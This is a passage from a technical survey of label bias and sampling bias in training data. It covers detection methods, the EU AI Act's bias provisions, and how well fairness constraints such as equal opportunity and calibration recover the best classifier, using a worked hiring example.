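- the cross-group gap is the chance that a positive from A outscores a negative from B, minus the chance that a positive from B outscores a negative from A.

In the running example, the within-group gap distinguishes the two biases. Group A's AUC is 0.80. Label bias lowers group B's AUC from 0.80 to 0.71 because the recorded negatives include many strong applicants. Sampling bias leaves B's AUC at 0.80 because it removes the same share of positives from every score level.

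Adding the cross-group gap to the within-group gap hides the difference between the two biases. If the model's only input is whether an applicant is strong or weak, the cross-group gap under label bias is −0.09, which cancels the within-group gap of 0.09. The Separation Difference is then zero, as it is under sampling bias. If the applicant's group is also an input, the model gives B's strong applicants lower scores than A's under either bias. The Separation Difference is then 0.19 for label bias and 0.16 for sampling bias, too close to tell them apart. An analyst who wants to know which bias is present should calculate the within-group gap separately.

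Ceccon and colleagues validated the profile by adding one kind of bias at a time and checking which measure responded. The expected measure responded on nearly all their datasets. The exception was Compas, where the Separation Difference barely rose as they flipped more labels, possibly because the other features reveal little about race, so a model can't easily lower one group's scores. But the measure did respond on Folktables, where the features reveal equally little about ethnicity.

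A larger gap in the validation is that it used only random under-sampling, so it never tested the Separation Difference against label-dependent sampling, the bias most easily confused with label bias. The profile also has no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and its recommended use is comparing datasets with one another.

The profile's third measure is the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other features. A high AUC means that those features contain strong proxies for the group, so a model can treat the groups differently even if it isn't given the protected attribute. On Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, Ceccon and colleagues found strong proxies and a high Separation Difference. Removing the most revealing feature made the model's decisions much fairer there but had almost no effect on Folktables. These results are useful for choosing a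 remedy, but the high Separation Difference on Adult does not prove that its labels are wrong. In that dataset, 45% of married people and 7% of the others are recorded as earning more than $50,000, and much of that difference could be real.

### Looking for individual wrong labels

Some methods try to identify individual mislabelled records. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) estimates each training record's influence on a model's predictions, on the theory that a wrong label affects the model in an unusual way. When 20% of the labels in one class were deliberately flipped, the method found nearly 90% of the altered records in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores.

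Mislabelled digits are easier to identify than mislabelled applicants because a digit's image almost always shows the correct label. Among B's strong applicants in the mislabelled data, 364 have negative labels, of whom 224 did well and 140 did not. All 364 have the same features, so no method that uses only features and labels can tell which of them did well. The company can still estimate how many labels are wrong, and that is enough for a diagnosis.

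Confident learning trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags records whose labels contradict a confident prediction. If the model's only input in the running example is whether an applicant is "strong" or "weak", it flags every strong applicant with a negative label and every weak one with a positive label. Those records make up 20% of group A under either bias. In group B they make up 32% under label bias and 20% under sampling bias, so the rate of suspected errors distinguishes the two.

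Whether the suspicious labels are mostly negative or mostly positive doesn't show which bias is present. Group A has 420 suspicious negatives and 420 suspicious positives. Group B has 364 suspicious negatives and 84 suspicious positives under label bias, and 140 and 60 under sampling bias. An auditor who noticed only that B's suspicious labels were mostly negative would suspect the labels in both datasets, although every label in the dataset with sampling bias is correct. The rates of suspicious labels distinguish the two biases so clearly only because the best rule in this example is wrong equally often about positives and negatives.

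Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, applied confident learning to image segmentation, where a label is an outline, such as the border of a face or a skin lesion. In a set of 30,000 face photographs, they shrank the outlines on some of the women's photographs and left the men's unchanged. With half of the women's outlines altered, the rate of suspected errors rose from 3.1% to 15.0% for women and stayed close to 3% for men. The audit's direction measure, surplus area minus missing area, was −6.1%, which correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

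When they compared the same kind of model with the original, correct outlines, the measure changed sign, to +5.9%. They call this an expected inversion. The model had learned to draw outlines between the true size and the shrunken one, so its predictions were larger than the shrunken labels, which seemed to lack area, and smaller than the correct labels, which seemed to have a surplus. The first comparison measures errors in the labels, and the second measures errors the model has learned from them. Anyone who uses clean labels to confirm an audit has to reverse the interpretation of the sign, or they will wrongly conclude that the annotators drew the outlines too large.

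The audit became weaker when every woman's outline was shrunken. The direction measure fell to −2.9% on the biased labels, because the model had learned the wrong size as normal. On the correct outlines, it was +18.0%, so a small clean sample helps most where the audit is least sensitive.

The audit's results were less clear on other datasets. On images of cells, where one style of annotation made the outlines about 4% too large, the suspected error rate for the affected group hardly moved from 10%. On photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before Parikh and colleagues introduced any bias. They could not tell whether the annotators had been less careful with the images of darker skin or those images were harder to read. Comparing the model's performance across groups worked less well than the audit. As the share of altered faces rose from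 half to three quarters, the performance gap measured on the biased outlines narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

### Evidence from outside the dataset

The easiest outside evidence to get is a count. If 1,400 members of B applied and only 1,000 are on file, 400 are missing. If the concern is people who never applied, the company needs a figure for the wider pool, such as the number of graduates in the relevant field.

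An unlabeled reference sample of features can reveal more. Strong applicants make up half of B's records under label bias but only 38% under sampling bias. With 1,000 records the standard error is about 1.5 points, so this 12-point gap is far clearer than the three points in the ceiling test. A change in the mix doesn't prove that the omissions depended on labels, because strong applicants may stay away regardless of how they would perform. The analyst can check this with the success rate of strong applicants who did enter the data, which stays at 80% if the omissions depended only on features and falls to 63% under the example's sampling bias.

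Blind relabelling tests the labels directly. The company could ask new reviewers to assess 100 of B's strong applicants with negative labels, without telling them the applicants' group or original labels. Perfectly accurate reviewers would overturn about 62 of the labels under label bias and none under sampling bias. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the batch should also include members of A and people with positive labels, to show how often reviewers overturn labels in general. The reviewers need evidence of how each person actually performed, because if they see only the CVs, they will mark strong applicants as likely to succeed under either bias. Names and schools can also reveal a person's group.

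A second outcome can replace the reviewers if it comes from a different source. In the US health-care case, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's risk levels with patients' actual health. As Favier and colleagues recount, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients at the same risk level, which showed that cost was a poor label for need. The hiring company might use sales figures. Suppose 90% of the people who truly did well meet a sales target and 30% of the others do. Among strong applicants with negative labels, 30% of group A would meet it. In group B the share would be 67% under label bias and 30% under sampling bias. The comparison fails if the second outcome has the same fault as the first, for example because the biased manager also assigns the best sales territories.

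When labels are selective, it can help if cases are assigned to decision-makers almost at random. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied defendants in New York City, where courts observe pretrial misconduct only among defendants whom a judge has released. The courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Comparing the judges shows how the misconduct rate among released defendants changes as judges release more people. Extending that trend gives an estimate of the rate if judges released everyone.

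For example, suppose judges who release 60%, 75% and 90% of a group see misconduct rates of 10%, 13% and 16% among those released. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives a misconduct rate of 18%. Doing this separately for each group estimates its true rate, including people whose outcomes nobody observed. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used such estimates to separate real differences in risk from unequal treatment, and attributed about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to unequal treatment.

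The estimate is most reliable when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then needs little extending. It also assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate. If police are quicker to arrest released Black defendants for the same behaviour, the extrapolated rate will contain that label bias in full. Random assignment can also help detect label bias. If managers rate randomly assigned applicants and one gives positive labels to 30% of group B while another gives them to 50%, differences between the applicants can't explain the gap. At least one manager is applying a different standard, though the rates don't show which.

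### When the groups really differ

Every test on the dataset compares the records with an assumption about the truth. If the assumption is wrong, a real difference between the groups can look exactly like a bias. Suppose B's strong applicants truly succeed 48% of the time and its weak ones 12%, perhaps because the company gives members of B less training. Accurate records would then be identical to the mislabelled data, with the same ratio of probabilities (0.6) and the same AUC for B (0.71).

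The sampled data could also have arisen without sampling bias. Group B might consist of just 1,000 people, 380 of them strong, with success rates of 63% and 10%. No statistic calculated from these records can show whether 400 more people existed. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures have this limit, and say that the numbers need to be complemented by arguments about where a pattern came from.

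Outside evidence can distinguish bias from a real difference between groups. If the sample matches the population in group proportions and feature mix, blind reviewers confirm the labels, and an independent outcome shows the same gap, a real difference is the most likely explanation. That difference may still be unjust. If people in different groups received unequal training, that is a reason to change the training, but altering the labels would hide the problem and make the predictions worse.

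### What EU law requires and permits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems for hiring and for assessing people's credit as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers, the organisations that develop such systems or have them developed, to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, which covers both sampling bias and label bias. The article names no test, and Ceccon and colleagues object that it leaves providers to guess how much effort is sufficient.

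These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to comply are late. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, is 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

The same law changed the rules on sensitive data. Every test that compares groups requires the analyst to know who belongs to which, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Sex and age are not on that restricted list. The new *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk systems use restricted data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary, under six conditions:

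- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use and applies strong security, including pseudonyms;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- the provider's records explain why it needed the data.

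Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, if the suspected bias could cause the kinds of harm listed in Article 10. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. According to the amending law, the permission takes effect before the postponed duties so that providers can prepare. The ban on sharing makes it harder to hand a full audit to an outside firm, but blind relabelling fits the rules well because the reviewers must not know which group each person belongs to anyway.

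### From observation to likely bias

The table assumes that group A's records are accurate. Its first two rows also assume that people with equal features have equal prospects, and the third assumes equal base rates.

| Observation | Likely explanation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| B's recorded probabilities are a constant fraction of A's | One-way label bias | A real difference of the same shape |
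| B's recorded odds are a constant fraction of A's | Label-dependent under-sampling | A real difference of the same shape |
| Some members of B have recorded probabilities clearly above the ceiling | Sampling bias; label bias confined to B cannot explain it alone | Unequal true base rates |
| B's AUC is lower than A's, while its headcount and feature mix match the population | Label bias | The features predict outcomes less well for B |
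| B has too few records, but its feature mix and success rates by type are right | Uniform under-sampling | An outdated population figure |
| B has too few strong applicants, and those on record succeed less often than they should | Label-dependent under-sampling | Both biases together |
| B has too few strong applicants, but those on record succeed as often as they should | Feature-dependent sampling | A reference sample from the wrong population |
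| Blind reviewers overturn negative labels more often in B than in A | Label bias | Reviewers who guess the group and overcompensate |
| Outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision | Selective labels | Label bias, if someone filled the gaps with negatives |
| Counts, reviewers and a second outcome all agree with the records | A real difference | A fault shared by every source |

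## Which fairness constraints recover the right classifier

A fairness constraint is appealing because the company doesn't have to estimate the flip rate or the retention rates. It trains on the biased records as they are, but considers only classifiers that meet the constraint. Blum and Stangl judge constraints by whether they make the classifier more accurate on the true population.

A constraint reduces the number of classifiers to choose from, so on accurate records it can only keep the error count the same or raise it. On biased records it can help if it removes classifiers that look good only because of the bias. Blum and Stangl identify two ways for this to go wrong. The best classifier may violate the constraint on the biased records, so training can't choose it. Or the best classifier may meet the constraint, but training chooses another permitted classifier that makes fewer errors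 on those records. The second problem can leave the company worse off than if it had imposed no constraint. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a geometric example.

For the running example, the table shows how many errors the classifier that training selects makes on the true labels of all 5,600 applicants. The best classifier makes 1,120 errors, so training recovered it wherever a cell shows that number. Meeting a constraint exactly can require accepting only some applicants of a type, and the figures assume that the company picks them at random.

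| Constraint | Label bias | Sampling bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,540 | 1,120 | 1,540 |
| Equal opportunity | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Equalized odds | 1,480 | 1,120 | 1,304 |
| Demographic parity | 1,120 | 1,201 | 1,201 |
| Calibration | 2,800 | 1,776 | 2,800 |

### How equal opportunity corrects wrong labels

On the mislabelled records, the best classifier makes 1,288 errors, 840 in group A and 448 in group B. If the company keeps the same rule for A but rejects everyone in B, the count falls to 1,260. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects everyone in B, and that classifier makes 1,540 errors on the true labels.

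If the company requires equal true positive rates, it can still use the best classifier, because this kind of label bias leaves that classifier's recorded rate unchanged at 80% in both groups. Rejecting everyone in B gives B a rate of zero, so the company would have to reject everyone in A as well. Rejecting A's strong applicants would turn 1,680 correct decisions into errors and 420 errors into correct decisions, a net increase of 1,260 recorded errors in A, while rejecting everyone in B would remove only 28. The best classifier makes 1,288 recorded errors, far fewer than rejecting everybody (2,520) or accepting everybody (3,080).

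The constraint works because it ties B's rule to A's. Group A's labels are accurate and there are more of them, so a rule that is too harsh on B adds many errors in A.

### The recovery theorem

Blum and Stangl prove that this works well beyond one example. Their theorem keeps the assumptions of their model: equal selection rates, error rates and base rates under the best classifier, and flips and omissions that don't depend on the features. It also assumes unlimited data, accurate records for A and a classifier that can apply a different rule to each group. Training with equal opportunity then recovers the best classifier if two conditions hold:

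(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)b+(1 − 2v) − e b-) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)b- − e b+(1 − 2v)) > 0

The first condition means that the best classifier makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everybody. Its first term is group A's contribution. Among the people the best classifier selects in A, a share 1 − e are positive and a share e are negative, a difference of 1 − 2e. The second term is the same difference for B, calculated from the records left after the omissions and flips. The second condition compares the best classifier with accepting everybody.

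For the mislabelled records, the first expression is 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44. Multiplying it by the 2,800 applicants whom the best classifier selects gives 1,232, the gap between 2,520 and 1,288. The second expression is 0.64. Multiplying it by the 2,800 applicants whom the best classifier rejects gives 1,792, the gap to accepting everybody.

These conditions are easy to meet when B is a minority. B's term in the first condition can't fall below −r however strong the bias is, so the condition holds for every flip rate below 1 and every positive retention rate if r is at most (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e)), which is 37.5% in the running example. Blum and Stangl give two similar guarantees, for r up to 1/4 if e is below 1/3 and for r up to 1/3 if e is below 1/4. The condition can fail for larger groups. If B were half of the population, as women often are, and e were still 0.2, equal opportunity would correct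 label bias only up to a flip rate of 75%. Above that rate, rejecting everybody would match the records better.

### Why only three classifiers matter

Countless classifiers satisfy equal opportunity, but the proof shows that the company needs to compare only three. The proof starts with any permitted classifier and improves it step by step.

A classifier can differ from the best one by rejecting people the best one accepts, accepting people the best one rejects, or both. Suppose that in group B it rejects one strong applicant and accepts four weak ones, where the best classifier would do the opposite. In the mislabelled records, a strong applicant has a 48% chance of a positive label and a weak one has a 12% chance, so the four weak applicants contribute as many recorded positives on average as the strong one would. On these records, accepting the strong applicant instead of the four weak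 ones leaves the true positive rate unchanged and removes three false positives on average. Repeating such swaps leaves a classifier that differs from the best one in only one of the two ways within each group.

Equal opportunity then requires any departure from the best classifier to be of the same kind and amount in both groups. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with that amount, so it is lowest at one of the extremes, which are the best classifier, rejecting everybody and accepting everybody. The theorem's two conditions rule out the last two. If either condition fails, the corresponding extreme has the fewest recorded errors, so the conditions cannot be loosened.

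Sharma and Deshpande derive the same conditions in a different way, which shows that the constraint only has to change the thresholds slightly. Without a constraint, applicants are accepted if their true probability exceeds 0.50 in A or 0.83 in B. Equal opportunity raises A's threshold and lowers B's. In the example, once A's threshold passes 0.504, B's drops below 0.80 and B's strong applicants are accepted. No decision in A changes, because nobody there has a probability between 0.50 and 0.504.

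### Equalized odds

Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, and this added requirement prevents it from correcting label bias. The best classifier's false positive rate, measured on the recorded labels, is 0.20 in A and 0.37 in B, so it violates the constraint.

Blum and Stangl illustrate this with a case where e is zero. The best classifier is perfect in group A, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. No classifier can match both rates on B's mislabelled records, because rejecting the mislabelled people would also reject correctly labelled people with the same features, which would lower the true positive rate.

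In the running example, training meets the constraint by making A's rule worse. The new rule rejects 120 of A's 2,100 strong applicants and accepts 480 of the weak ones, which raises A's false positive rate to 0.37 and leaves its true positive rate at 0.80. Group B gets the right rule, but the classifier still makes 1,480 errors on true labels, only 60 fewer than with no constraint. All 360 of the avoidable errors are in group A, so a company that checked only group B would think the remedy had worked.

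Sampling bias changes neither rate, so the best classifier meets equalized odds. Blum and Stangl prove that recovering that classifier with equalized odds requires the same condition as with equal opportunity. The table shows no benefit because the example's sampling bias is too weak to mislead ordinary training. If b+ were 0.2 instead of 3/7, the data would contain 112 positives and 140 negatives among B's strong applicants. Ordinary training would then produce a classifier that rejects them, and adding either constraint would produce one that accepts them.

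### The dispute over demographic parity

Blum and Stangl dismiss demographic parity under both biases and leave it out of their summary of results. Their counterexample uses sampling bias, with p = 1/2, e = 0 and b+ = 1/2. Half of B's positives are missing, so the best classifier selects half of A's records but only a third of B's, which violates demographic parity. For label bias, they give no counterexample and say only that demographic parity has similar limitations.

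In the paper's own model, demographic parity still recovers the best classifier under label bias. That classifier selects the same share of both groups, and label bias can't change selection rates, so it meets demographic parity on the mislabelled records too. It also makes the fewest errors on those records of any classifier that meets the constraint. Rejecting everyone in B again means rejecting everyone in A, so the company faces the same comparison of 1,288 errors with 2,520 and 3,080.

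Two later papers support this. Favier and colleagues use the same argument to conclude that any model that minimises the gap in selection rates approaches the fair distribution. That goes slightly too far, since rejecting everybody also closes the gap, and the error count has to exclude that option. Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier:

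b+(1 − e)(1 − 2e − 2r(v − e)) + e b-(1 − 2e − 2r(1 − e)) > 0

b+ e(1 − 2r(1 − v) − 2e(1 − r)) + (1 − e)b-(1 − 2e(1 − r)) > 0

If both retention rates are 1, so that label bias is the only problem, these simplify to exactly the conditions for equal opportunity.

Blum and Stangl are right about sampling bias, where requiring equal selection rates makes the classifier worse. The company wants to select half of group A, so it must also select half of group B's 1,000 records. Only 380 of those are strong applicants, so it fills the remaining 120 places from the 620 weak ones. Ordinary training, without the constraint, had already found the best classifier. Applied to the true population, the new rule would select about 60% of group B and 50% of group A, and it would make 81 more errors than the unconstrained classifier.

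Favier and colleagues draw the general conclusion from their result on the changed mix of features. Under this kind of bias, even the fair model shows a gap on the records, so a company that removes the gap favours group B.

Sharma and Deshpande's conditions seem to contradict this. For the example's sampling bias, the two expressions are 0.28 and 0.58, both positive, so demographic parity should recover the best classifier. The apparent contradiction arises because the derivation in the paper's appendices averages the selection rate over the original mix of features, before anyone dropped out, and the proof then treats the rate on the biased data as equal to it. The two rates are equal if only labels have changed, but not after label-dependent under-sampling. In the example, the best rule selects 50% of group B but 38% of the group's records in the biased data.

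The theorem therefore applies to a company that knows B's true mix of features, perhaps from a reference sample, which needs no labels. If the company measured selection rates on that sample, the best classifier would select half of each group and demographic parity would do no harm. A company with only the biased records can't use the theorem to justify imposing demographic parity under sampling bias.

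### Calibration

Of the constraints in the table, calibration does the most damage. Blum and Stangl note that people argue less about it than about the other criteria, so a company might well choose it as the safe option.

Both biases lower the recorded share of positives among B's strong and weak applicants alike, so the best classifier violates calibration on the records. To satisfy calibration, training has to lower the recorded share of positives among A's selected applicants and raise it among B's rejected applicants. Under the example's sampling bias, it does this by accepting 39% of A's weak applicants and rejecting 39% of B's strong ones. The resulting classifier makes 1,776 errors on the true population, compared with 1,120 under ordinary training.

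Blum and Stangl prove that calibration leads to a worse classifier than the best one whenever b+ is below 1 and b- is 1, even if ordinary training would have been right. If (1 − e)b+ is less than e, the outcome is absurd. The only way to satisfy calibration is to give everyone in one group a positive prediction and everyone in the other a negative one. (They count the constraint as met when a group has nobody with a given prediction.)

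Their proof covers sampling bias, but the mislabelled records in the running example produce the same outcome. Half of A's applicants have positive labels, so however the company divides them, at least one part must be 50% positive or more. No part of B can match that, because even its strong applicants are only 48% positive. The solution with the fewest errors on the records accepts all of A and rejects all of B, and it makes 2,800 errors on the true labels.

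### When the base rate looks right

An alternative to a constraint is to give B's recorded positives more weight until B's base rate matches A's. Blum and Stangl show that this recovers the best classifier under either bias alone, but they also give a case where it fails under two biases together.

Suppose group B has 800 members, a true base rate of 25% and features that predict the true label perfectly. The company mislabels half of the 200 positives and loses the records of two thirds of the 600 negatives. In the paper's terms, e = 0, p = 1/4, v = 1/2, b+ = 1 and b- = 1/3. The remaining records cover 100 positives labelled correctly, 100 positives labelled negative and 200 true negatives. The recorded positive rate is therefore 100 out of 400, or 25%, so reweighting changes nothing because this already matches the true base rate. Half of the people who should be selected are labelled negative,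 so on these records the best classifier makes as many errors as one that rejects everyone in B.

A slightly stronger version makes training produce the wrong classifier. With v = 0.6 and b- = 0.2, there are 80 recorded positives, 120 positives mislabelled as negative and 120 true negatives. The recorded base rate is still 25%, but most of the 200 people who should be selected are now recorded as negative, so training rejects them all. If B were a quarter of the population, equal opportunity would still recover the best classifier, because rejecting those 200 people would avoid 40 recorded errors in B but the matching rejections in A would add 600.

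Matching base rates can still work when both biases are present. In the running example with both, it would count each of B's positives about 4.6 times. The strong applicants' 144 positives would then outweigh their 236 negatives, while the weak applicants' 36 positives would not outweigh their 584 negatives, so training would find the best classifier. The method fails when the two biases shift the base rate in opposite directions and hide each other. Comparing base rates alone would miss that case, but a headcount would reveal the missing records.

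### Less tidy populations

The theorem assumes that everyone's label contradicts the best classifier's prediction with the same probability, e. Sharma and Deshpande relax this by letting the probability differ from person to person, up to a limit below 1/2. The two conditions stay the same, except that the limit replaces e. If the limit is 0.2, for example, some strong applicants could have an 80% chance of doing well and others a 99% chance.

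Their extension also requires the company to assume that the best classifier has equal true positive rates in both groups. They don't state this as a separate assumption but infer it from equal base rates and equal selection rates, which no longer works once the uncertainty varies. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50% and the best classifier selects half of each. If it is never wrong in A but wrong 10% of the time in B, the true positive rates are 100% and 90%.

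Even with that assumption, the result holds only if nobody has a true probability between 20% and 80%, and real applicant pools include many such people. To handle them, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that can abstain, for instance by passing a case to a human reviewer, at a fixed penalty per case. With a penalty of 0.2, the best such classifier abstains on everyone between 20% and 80%. According to their theorem, if it satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, then under the same two conditions, ordinary equal-opportunity training on the biased data produces a classifier that makes the same decisions on all of those cases.

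One step of that proof assumes that nobody is in the middle range, so the guarantee may fail when some people are. Suppose A has many applicants with a 70% chance of doing well and B, a very small group, has none. Accepting A's borderline applicants improves the training objective and raises A's true positive rate. To keep the rates equal, the trained classifier may then accept members of B with only a 10% chance of doing well, whom the abstaining classifier would have rejected. The guarantee is more reliable when borderline applicants are about equally common in both groups.

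Sharma and Deshpande also study repeated bias, as might occur if each year's records passed through the same faulty process. The running example contradicts their conclusion that recovery must eventually fail if every round loses some of B's true negatives. B never has more than 700 strong applicants on record after any number of rounds, so rejecting them all avoids at most 700 errors, while the matching rejections in A still add 1,260. In practice, the company would run out of records for B long before this reasoning failed. The proof keeps the weight on the constraint constant, but training would adjust it as B's records dwindled.

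### Limited data and shared rules

With finite data, the recorded rates in B are only estimates, so a constraint can equalize rates that are wrong by chance. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated Blum and Stangl's sampling bias and trained with equalized odds. Even fairly simple regression models needed a lot of data to recover the best classifier. With smaller datasets and little to moderate bias, the constraint did no better than ordinary training. This second result is weaker evidence against the constraint than it seems, because moderate sampling bias often leaves ordinary training with no error for the constraint to correct.

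Many companies also fit one model to everyone, which the theorem doesn't cover. Maity and colleagues analyse a constraint that requires equal error rates in both groups when the training data suffer from uniform under-sampling. Suppose the ordinary model is wrong about 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and the constrained model is wrong about 20% of each. If A makes up 75% of the true population, the constraint raises the overall error rate from 15% to 20%. It would lower the overall rate only if A made up less than half of the true population. So when B is only mildly under-represented, requiring equal error rates is likely to make the model less accurate overall, although it helps the members of B.

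### When the bias depends on features

Equal opportunity relies on B's recorded true positive rate being correct, and feature-dependent bias can change that rate. In the earlier case where half of B's strong candidates never apply, ordinary training finds the best classifier. But that classifier's recorded true positive rate is 0.67 in B and 0.80 in A, so equal opportunity excludes it.

Training closes the gap by accepting 280 of B's 700 weak applicants. On the true population this adds 168 errors, all in B, the group the company meant to help. The constraint is therefore the wrong remedy when the data include too few of B's strong applicants but show the right success rate for those included.

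### When the groups really differ

The theorem also depends on the two groups being equally predictable. Suppose B's records are completely accurate, but the features predict outcomes less well for its members, so that 70% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones do well. The base rates are still equal, but the best classifier has a true positive rate of 0.70 in B and 0.80 in A. Under equal opportunity, the company would also accept 233 of B's weak applicants to close the gap, which would add 93 errors even though the data are unbiased.

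Equal base rates are the assumption most open to dispute. Blum and Stangl admit that it may not be realistic everywhere, but defend it with evidence that some alleged crimes are about equally common across groups whose arrest rates differ widely. That is a good reason to assume equal base rates for those crimes, but a company would need its own evidence to assume them for job performance or loan repayment. Akpinar and colleagues point out that when base rates differ, the best classifier violates equalized odds, so training with that constraint can't recover that classifier.

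In the running example, imposing equal opportunity adds few errors if the records turn out to be accurate. If B's strong applicants really succeeded 48% of the time, the best rule would be to reject everyone in B, which would make 1,260 errors. A classifier under equal opportunity would select the strong applicants and make 1,288 errors, or 28 more. If the records are mislabelled instead, the constraint prevents 420 errors. A company that cared only about the number of errors should therefore impose it if it thought the chance of label bias was above 28 in 448, or about 6%.

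As the recorded gap widens, the company needs to be surer of label bias before it imposes equal opportunity. With a flip rate of 0.8, equal opportunity would still select every strong applicant in B, though only 16% of them would have positive labels. This would again prevent 420 errors if the labels were wrong, but would add 476 if the 16% were real. The company would therefore need to be at least 53% sure of label bias to expect fewer errors with the constraint. That confidence has to come from blind relabelling or another outside check.

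## Correcting biased labels

Fairness constraints leave the wrong labels in the data, but a company can also try to correct them. The remedies closest to the source of the error need the fewest assumptions. Ideally, the company would record a more accurate measure of the outcome for everyone. If it can't, it can have reviewers check some of the labels and correct the rest by calculation. A company with no trustworthy labels has to make assumptions about what accurate ones would look like.

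### Replacing the label

The best-documented case is a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it. Health systems used its scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex conditions. The industry estimates that similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues linked the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to medical records and insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

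The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so a calibration check against the recorded label would have shown little error. But cost was a biased label, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

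They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
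| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model worse at predicting costs. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health, which the test measured. Diagnoses can be biased too. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that diagnosis codes also reflect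 unequal access to care, because a condition that no doctor has looked for doesn't appear in the records.

The new label doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier hiring example, 90% of the people who truly did well met a sales target, as did 30% of the others. If the company trained on that target instead of the manager's ratings, 78% of strong applicants and 42% of weak ones would have a positive label in both groups. Although the target is often wrong, ordinary training would then find the best classifier, because the error rates are the same in both groups and too low to move either type of applicant across the 50% cut-off.

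### Leaving out features or records

A company that has to keep a biased label can still choose which features to use. Extra features normally improve predictions, but *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that under label bias, extra features can make predictions of the true outcome worse. If the model's prediction is linear in a feature, the company should drop that feature when its correlations with the recorded label and the true label have opposite signs among people who are alike on the other features.

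Their main example is a model trained on arrests to predict crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood as a feature will therefore raise the risk score of the person who is less likely to offend.

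The company can measure how a feature correlates with the recorded label, but it has to assume whether the feature's correlation with the true label is positive or negative. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on data from 25,918 felony arrests, using real rearrests and simulated reoffending. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that, among people with the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. Leaving it out did harm when they assumed a strong enough link in the opposite direction.

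They also returned to the health-care case, using a synthetic copy of the data. A model that predicted costs from 128 measures of current health found more high-need patients than one that also used demographics and past costs, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients. So leaving out features can help even when nobody can change the label.

In the running example, group membership predicts the recorded label, but it doesn't help predict the true one once the company knows whether an applicant is strong or weak. Across both groups, 72% of strong applicants and 18% of weak ones have a positive label, so ordinary training without group membership finds the best classifier. Leaving out group membership works only if one rule suits both groups. In the earlier small-firms case, 600 of A's weak applicants had the same features as B's strong ones. Only 35% of these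 1,300 applicants combined would have positive labels, so the classifier would still reject B's strong applicants.

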